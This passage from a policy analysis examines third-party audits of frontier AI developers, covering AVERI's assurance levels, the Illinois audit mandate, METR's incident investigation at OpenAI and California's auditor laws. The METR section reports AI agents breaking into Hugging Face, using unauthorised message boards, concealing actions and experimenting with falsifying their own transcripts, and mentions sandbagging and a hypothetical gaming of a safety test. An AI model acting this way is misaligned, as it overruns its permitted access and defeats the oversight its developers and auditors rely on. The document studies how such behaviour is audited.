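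The second exception addresses a real shortage of experts, and it would be unreasonable to delay a model indefinitely because none was free. But a developer can make its own search fail by offering a low fee, too little time or poor access, and then report that nobody suitable applied. The requirement to justify a failed search to the AI Office is therefore important, and its value depends on how closely the office reads the explanation.

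### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026. It came from AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, with contributors from more than two dozen organisations. The proposal would have auditors examine all three objects, and its four AI Assurance Levels make explicit how much an audit could miss:

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
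|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries, limited internal information, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, wider interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
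| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal calls its cost estimates highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, cost is a weak objection to the lower levels, since $1 million is 1% of the $100 million training cost at which SB 1047 would have applied. Feasibility is a bigger problem. AVERI recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

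AAL-1 could easily widen the expectation gap. Its auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and AVERI concedes that some other fields would not call the work an audit. An auditor would typically conclude that it found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing, and the company could advertise that result as "independently audited".

The proposal sets stricter payment rules for the higher levels. Someone other than the auditee would have to pay for an AAL-3 audit, but a developer could still pay directly for AAL-1 or AAL-2. AVERI wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

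AVERI also wanted audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client, and noted that other fields often limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly total. Under a 15% limit, a firm whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven clients. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor, so AVERI suggested that the limit might have to be higher, or that firms could earn money from other AI companies and other kinds of work. A higher limit would let firms depend more on a single client.

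Some contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain business from compulsory audits, much as Colonel Carter's accountants did in 1933. But the proposal also includes a body like the PCAOB that could revoke auditors' accreditation, which Carter did not propose for his members.

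## The Illinois audit mandate of July 2026

Illinois kept the kind of audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but these companies do not need a published frontier AI framework or an auditor until 1 January 2028.

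Section 10(d) requires each covered developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer therefore chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act limits that choice, but legislators added the limits only in the last days before the bill passed.

### Sixteen days in the legislature

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, SB 315 had been idle since April 2025 when Senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced its whole text on 11 May 2026. Her first version contained no test of an auditor's competence or independence (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026). Two days later, Senate Republican leader John Curran told a committee that he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It's Only the First Step*, 2026).

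Edly-Allen answered much of his objection in a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May. Its audit clause became law unchanged:

| | 11 May version | 19 May version, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No test | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring frontier safety experts |
| Independence | Only the word "independent" | No financial interest either way; no fee tied to results |
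| Method | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Faults to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| State's access to the report on request | Redactions only where federal law requires them | The same redactions as the public version |
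| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |

The second version has much better rules on who may audit and somewhat worse rules on what outsiders learn. According to Schweikert, the changes reflected requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the nonprofit Secure AI, which supported the audits. Anthropic is likely to be audited, and it is unclear which changes the company asked for.

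The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after the text first appeared. By then Curran had become a co-sponsor. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour.

### A test of whom the auditor has hired

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act does not specify who judges this competence, so in practice the developer makes the first judgment when it hires the auditor.

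Curran's neighbour would now fail unless he had once hired a frontier safety expert. But this part of the test depends on an auditor's hiring history, not its skill. An accounting firm that hired two safety researchers for another project has the required experience, even if neither of them works on the audit. On a literal reading, a leading safety researcher who has never employed anyone would fail. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues summarise the clause as requiring the auditor to have technical expertise, which would be a more sensible rule but is not quite what the legislature wrote.

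The drafting has some logic, since the IAASB also lets auditors rely on specialists. But Illinois could have copied the IAASB's condition that the auditor stay involved in the specialists' work.

The Act creates no licence or disciplinary body for auditors, and no register like the one California took up later in 2026. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". They co-founded AIQA Global, an AI assurance company that could profit from such a profession, but their description of the text is accurate. Britain's Act of 1900 also set no qualification for auditors, though companies could by then hire chartered accountants.

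The Act penalizes only developers for audit failures, so a careless auditor risks no fine under it. However, the lead auditor must sign the report, which must name everyone who worked on the audit.

### What counts as a financial interest

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", and it may not make any payment, or the amount of one, depend on the audit's results. The Act does not define "financial interest". The SEC's rules use the phrase for investments such as shares, and if Illinois courts read it the same way, it would not cover most ordinary business dealings.

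Suppose a developer hired an evaluator to test a model last year and now wants the same evaluator to do the audit. The evaluator probably qualifies if it has been paid in full and neither company owns part of the other. If the developer still owes it $200,000, the answer is less clear, because a creditor has a stake in its debtor's survival. Either way, the evaluator may be reviewing its own work, because the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. A research relationship need not involve a financial interest, so the Malackowskis go too far in claiming that the Act forbids the research relationships many evaluation labs have with developers.

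Free computing credits are harder to classify. A research group with $200,000 of unspent credits from a developer owns something that only the developer can honour, which looks like a financial interest. But outsiders often need credits to test a model at all, and credits used only for the audit are more like access than a gift. Once the group has spent its credits, the case that it has a forbidden interest is much weaker, even if it hopes for more.

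An auditor who hopes for reappointment can easily meet the Act's independence requirements. The Act expressly allows fees, and it does not limit how long an auditor may stay with a client or how much of its income that client may provide. A contract that promised renewal in return for a clean report would probably break the rule on payment, but even without such a promise, an auditor can see that a harsh report could cost it next year's fee.

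Whether a former employee who still owns shares in the developer may audit it depends on whether the ban covers individual staff or only the audit firm. The ban applies to the "third party" that the developer retains. A former safety manager who audits alone is that third party, so her shares are a forbidden interest. If she joins a large audit firm, the third party is the firm, which owns no shares, so the ban may not apply. The legislature seems to have expected some staff to have conflicts, because the audit report must disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved". The Act also sets no waiting period, so she could soon be reviewing her old team's work.

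The clause also allows the auditor and the developer to share an investor. Suppose a venture fund owns 5% of a developer worth $100 billion and 30% of an auditor worth $50 million. Neither company has an interest in the other. But an audit report that cut the developer's value by 1% would cost the fund $50 million, over three times the value of its stake in the auditor. The clause also names the developer but not its affiliates, so a developer's parent company could arguably own the auditor.

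The rule may be too strict about indirect holdings. The SEC tolerates small ones, but Illinois makes no such exception. An accounting firm that invests in an index fund arguably has a financial interest in every listed developer the fund holds. Excluding such firms would shrink an already small pool of auditors for almost no gain in independence.

### The developer's own framework as the standard

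The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in section 15, so the auditor need not check whether a developer met it. The omission is odd, because the Act lets developers comply through a federal regime only if that regime's audits cover incident reporting.

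Under Section 10, the audit covers more than public products, because the framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also follow its framework, and the auditor must assess the internal controls meant to ensure this. DLA Piper notes that the Act does not define "internal controls".

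The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate, a judgment that California's SB 1047 would have required. The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, but the Act sets no minimum standard for most of them. An auditor could report that a framework fails to cover thresholds, but a framework with a threshold that is far too high would still meet the requirement to describe an approach.

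*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), which supports the Act, calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason. It criticizes some developers' frameworks for promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can audit. The Act gives developers a reason to write more of these. A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but it can hardly break a promise that it "may" do something. A developer that materially weakens its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days, but it does not have to explain a framework that was vague from the start.

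Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company announces that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to ask whether the company had good grounds for the claim. This brings the audit closer to assessing the model's safety than the framework rules do.

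The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material" deviations, but the Act does not specify an assurance level, the period the audit covers, or a deadline for finishing it. The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of required compliance to examine.

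### Documents, staff and models

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. Test records and internal memos should qualify. The auditor's right to question staff or test a model is much less certain.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a test of 200 questions about biological weapons. A new model answers 126 correctly, which is 63%. An engineer then removes 20 of the questions it got right, calling them faulty. The score drops to 106 out of 180, or about 59%, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

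An auditor who sees only the final score would conclude that the developer has complied. The auditor has a strong claim to see the full log, which would show the deleted questions. The auditor would probably also want to ask the engineer why the questions were deleted, but the Act gives no express right to interviews. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires platforms to answer their auditors' questions.

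Rerunning the test would show what the model scores on all 200 questions, but the word "materials" does not clearly cover a working model. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about the model requires access to it, and the developer could reply that its own records are enough. The developer could not justify refusing access by saying it would first have to publish a transparency report, because the Act does not count giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation as deploying it.

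If the developer and auditor disagree over what is "reasonably necessary", the Act gives the auditor no way to appeal. The attorney general could argue that an audit without proper access was not the audit the Act requires, but would first have to learn about the dispute. The Act does not require a developer to report dismissing its auditor, and its whistleblower protections cover employees but not outside auditors.

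A developer may also impose security protocols, including confidentiality requirements, review only on its premises, and limits on taking notes or copying documents. These restrictions are reasonable for model weights and weapons research. They could hinder the audit elsewhere, because an auditor who cannot take notes on a 300-page decision log will struggle to write a detailed report or defend it later. The report must still describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor relied only on documents.

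### A report that the developer may redact

The developer must publish the audit report with a summary, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, within 30 days of receiving it. It may first redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

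Embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction, but an outsider cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a trade secret or a damaging finding. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The 11 May version of the bill would have given officials nearly all of it. The enacted Act lets them request the report, but only with the redactions allowed in the public version, so a request adds little to the copy they already have. Another section exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently thought officials would obtain some of them.

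### Auditing standards for AI safety

American accountants can look up the generally accepted auditing standards they have to follow, but frontier AI safety has no comparable standards. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026), a vice president of the technology trade association NetChoice, told a House committee that companies could not comply with standards that did not exist. She also objected to a ban on "unreasonable" risk and a definition of child safety risk. The House passed the bill unamended the next day, and neither provision appears in the Act. Bos did not mention either one in the veto request she sent the governor a week later.

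Her main point is partly right. An accounting firm could use general assurance standards such as ISAE 3000 to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But these standards do not specify how many attempts to defeat a model's safeguards are enough, or how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

The Act's phrase could refer to such general standards or to future ones written for AI safety. Developers can comply in 2028 if it refers to general standards, though perhaps with audits that have little technical depth, but if it refers to AI safety standards, no developer can comply until someone writes them. A court would presumably prefer the first reading, since legislatures seldom intend to require something impossible.

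The state has few ways to settle the question before the first audits. The Act does not expressly let the emergency management agency make rules about auditors. The NYU center suggests that the agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. This seems worth doing, and the agency can charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act. The attorney general, who alone can sue for the main penalties, could announce what sort of audit the office would accept. The legislature could amend the Act in 2027, but the agency's first report with recommended changes is not due until January 2029.

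Courts are unlikely to do much to clarify these clauses. English judges defined an auditor's duties in the 1890s because liquidators of failed companies sued. The Illinois Act creates no private right to sue, so a court will rule on the clauses mainly if the attorney general brings a case.

In the meantime, developers can start writing the terms themselves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises them to look for auditors now and to put security protocols into engagement agreements well before 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit. This is sensible advice for a client, but it may let developers' lawyers write the first working definition of "reasonably necessary". Later auditors could cite those early audits as "best practices".

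### Who will do the work

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, thinks developers could use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Latham & Watkins warn that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The Malackowskis largely agree, but expect the accounting firms to hire the technical staff they need. They think fitting that expertise into an audit method will be harder. A joint team seems the most likely solution for 2028, and the competence clause allows it, since an accounting firm can contract with experts.

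Industry groups wanted Illinois to wait. *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked the state to find out first whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, who would hold them accountable and whether they need a licence. It recommended Virginia's approach of ordering a study on whether independent verification of AI systems is feasible. These are good questions, and the Act leaves most of them open. But a study does not give anyone a reason to train as an auditor, and the association's members include technology companies, some of which might prefer a long delay.

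Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told legislators that audits would be an expensive burden on startups with few or no lawyers. The objection is weak because the rule applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Kudon argued that $500 million will not be much money as AI grows, but a company with that much revenue can presumably afford a lawyer.

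The NYU center argues that the Act will be a "catalyst" for auditing expertise and that the delay until 2028 leaves enough time to develop it. The Malackowskis defend the Act similarly, comparing it to the Chicago Board of Trade's grading of grain, the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. They say the market trusts a new technology or product only after someone finds a way to measure it and a profession then forms around the measurement.

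This defence is partly convincing, because a legal requirement does create paying customers, and employers covered by New York City's hiring law found auditors without an established profession. The historical examples support it less. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had auditors when Congress acted in 1933. Insurers wanted honest tests of electrical products because they paid for fire damage, and grain buyers wanted honest grades. An AI developer that hires an auditor has much less reason than those insurers and buyers to want problems found.

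Demand for audits can also produce auditors who report whatever their clients want. Gujarat's pollution auditors had steady work and the required degrees, but many invented readings for the plants that hired them. Illinois has created demand for audits without adopting any of the reforms that researchers tested in Gujarat. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the bill a positive development but worried that its modest standards could become "the long-term norm". That seems a real risk, since firms that build a business on the 2028 rules will have a reason to oppose stricter ones.

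## Outside investigations of AI companies in summer and autumn 2026

The Illinois Act does not require anyone to hire an auditor before 2028, so the outsiders who examined AI companies in 2026 worked on terms they had negotiated with those companies. OpenAI's terms are unusually well documented. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, about 700 of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and the conditions they worked under.

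### METR's terms at OpenAI

Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked under contract to METR. Nobody had licensed them, and OpenAI in effect judged their competence by inviting them. It planned for them to spend two days on its premises but asked them back twice, for a total of six days.

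METR had already urged AI companies to have independent researchers investigate or review serious incidents, The Decoder reported. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

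The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix it. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation therefore examined the agents much more closely than it examined the company.

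The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the models' written reasoning, and the contents of the agents' main message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

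At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, it added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then sampled 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

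This was a good audit test because readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's word that the set was nearly complete. They still had to rely on OpenAI's attestation that it had not redacted the transcripts, and that the researchers were missing no critical steps from the period between 26 June and 6 July. The auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill had accepted a certificate from the mill's manager in much the same way, though Wijk and colleagues told readers which claims came from the company.

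### OpenAI's right to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The researchers also changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on it.

In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. This is a useful safeguard because the investigators vouch for the redactions, whereas under the Illinois Act the developer explains its own.

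The terms had been stricter in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with this power can delay a whole post over one sentence it finds awkward.

### Free credits and an unreliable assistant

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The computing for this one incident cost about as much as AVERI estimates for an entire audit at its most basic level. Without free credits, METR would have struggled to do the same work unless a donor had paid for the computing.

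The researchers needed so much computing because there was too much evidence for them to read themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of ordinary English, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents they were investigating were copies of that model.

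According to Wijk and colleagues, the assistant overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's own name for the exercise, a "slop-vestigation", and notes that the tool, the subject and the funder all came from the same company.

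The researchers knew the subject well but lacked time and a reliable tool, so a qualification rule would not have helped much here. They could have used another developer's model to avoid the conflict, but that might have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. A freely downloadable model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided both problems, though it might have been less capable.

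The report still contained plenty that a company would rather not publish, including the number of agents that joined the attack and their experiments in falsifying their own transcripts. This is decent evidence that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill can report unwelcome facts, but it gives no reassurance about the subjects that OpenAI kept out of scope.

### The wish to be invited back

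In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this worry affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their main conclusions.

Another METR employee, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She wrote two bills on AI auditors, so she had a reason to stress the problem, but METR's staff had no such reason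 to admit that it affected them.

A nonprofit evaluator that hopes for further access is in much the same position as an accountant who hopes to be reappointed, except that it could lose the chance to study the most advanced models rather than a fee. Refusing payment does not remove that worry, and neither would a ban on financial interests like the one in Illinois. It would help more if someone other than the company chose the evaluator, as advisers to California's governor later suggested the state consider.

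In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter on outside investigations of AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. METR disclosed its conflicts well, but its investigation fell short of the letter's terms on editorial control and access. Admitting several groups should help counter the pressure on evaluators to be polite, because an evaluator that leaves out an awkward finding risks embarrassment if another reports it. Evaluators who signed stood to gain access, though an honest auditor would want the same terms.

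Voluntary investigations can have an advantage over mandatory ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the same outlet that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. This can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need. OpenAI tripled METR's time on site and supplied more data than it had first offered, which a company acting only under legal orders might have refused to do. But a company can withdraw voluntary help just as easily, and no outsider can make it explain why.

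### The September pledges and three dismissals

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access". Until recently, evaluators had often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this argument, but its point about timing is correct.

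Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked this to their dealings with outside evaluators:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post).
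- Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI rejected these accounts and said an investigation had confirmed that all three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broke clear policies. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter post by thezvi that sides with the researchers, also reports OpenAI's position that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that the company fired no one for raising safety concerns. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published.

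Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about who may share them, and an employee could break those rules while sincerely trying to help an investigation. Or OpenAI may have used the rules as a pretext. Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups would now fear for their jobs. That could well happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

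### What OpenAI contracted for in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. It said the agreements also supported its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
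| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

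The evaluators get much more access than the public, including to source code, training data and unreleased models where their work requires it, but much less than an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four evaluators had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the article's criticism.

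OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Both sides have been writing their own norms. Apollo Research published its policy on conflicts of interest in November 2025, and OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois will require an audit of roughly this kind from 2028. The November projects may reveal more about the models than a compliance audit would, but they would give OpenAI little practice at being audited for compliance.

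The publishing terms are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may also publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, a freedom it regards as essential.

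### Why contact with staff is a question of scope

Auditors usually have to ask for a record before they can see it, and staff often know which records to ask for. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". During METR's investigation, several OpenAI researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which was before the period METR had agreed to examine. OpenAI had also disclosed the earlier boards in a public talk, but investigators cannot count on such disclosures.

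Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Requiring corroboration is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, but making Apollo tell the company who has come forward is much harder to defend.

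Suppose an engineer knows that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, and the records given to Apollo do not show it. The contract covers monitoring, so the gap should be in scope. But the engineer is not on the approved list and remembers what happened in October, so she keeps quiet, and Apollo never learns about the gap. The effect is the same as if OpenAI had excluded that week from the contract.

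A law could let employees speak to an auditor in confidence about anything the audit covers, and forbid the company from punishing them for it. It could also require the auditor to keep trade secrets confidential, so that the company could still discipline an employee who disclosed them to anyone else.

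## Licensing and assigning AI auditors: California and Congress, July to December 2026

In 2026 OpenAI could negotiate its own terms with outside evaluators, partly because no American law then in force governed who could examine a frontier developer. In September California passed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license some auditors and make the largest developers hire them. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both call a government-approved private assessor an independent verification organisation (IVO).

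Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California laws on 9 September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, despite the headline. In November, a group of experts advising Newsom recommended that the state require audits.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audits | FRONTIER Act: IVOs | California's November report |
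|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Audit team needs the necessary skills; no entry test | State agency judges expertise before designation | Experience of hiring frontier safety experts | Commerce Department approves methods and reviews staff qualifications | Needed to keep a licence |
| Independence | No interest likely to impair it; 12-month bar for some former employees | No dependence on the client for operations or management | No financial interest either way | Independent of the AI industry | Needed to keep a licence |
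| Scope | Controls needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system | Whether the developer follows its framework | Whether its safeguards are adequate | Training, development and deployment |
| Appointment | Left open | Left open | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | State might assign |
| Payment | Reasonable fee | Market-rate fee, not tied to results | Fee not tied to results | Commerce sets conflict rules | Surcharge on audit fees, for public computing |
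| Discipline | Removal from register | Loss of designation | None for auditors | Loss of licence | Loss of licence |
| Legal force | Law; must register from 2029 | Law; designation is voluntary | Bill | Bill | Recommendation |

### California's register of auditors

Under the California statute reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit of whether a developer had followed its framework would probably count. METR's investigation at OpenAI probably would not have counted, because it examined what the agents had done rather than whether OpenAI had complied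 with a statute.

Some of the auditors' work will come from other laws. SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Those auditors will probably have to register.

An auditor registers by paying a fee, listing any certifications, describing its services in up to 500 words and submitting its operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. It does not have to pass an examination or show experience, and the statute gives the agency no express ground for rejecting an applicant. The competence rule applies later, to the people assigned to an audit, who must together have the knowledge and skills it needs. Someone without that knowledge and those skills could therefore register, but would break the law by auditing a frontier developer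 alone.

Clients may mistake a registration number for a qualification. Auditors must display the number in all their advertising, but the statement that California does not endorse them only has to appear on the agency's website. A weak auditor could use its number much as the fraudulent companies Robert Lowe described in 1856 used their registration.

The independence rules are broader than those in Illinois. They cover business and employment ties, as well as financial ones, that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence. An auditor also may not evaluate a system or control that it designed or operated for the client.

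An audit firm may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of that audit. If a safety manager leaves a developer in January to join an audit firm, she cannot audit her old department until the following January. The firm could immediately assign her to audit another part of the company.

Moving from auditor to client is easier than the reverse. An auditor may not seek a job with the client while working on the audit, but can apply the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months. Without that wait, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to please it throughout the audit, even without mentioning a job. AB 1405 also does not limit how long an auditor can keep a client or how much of its income can come from one client.

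The report has to cover the scope, the results, possible remedies and whether the client followed its own safety protocols. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access. If a developer refused to let its auditor interview an engineer, for example, the auditor would have to report the refusal. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client, but does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

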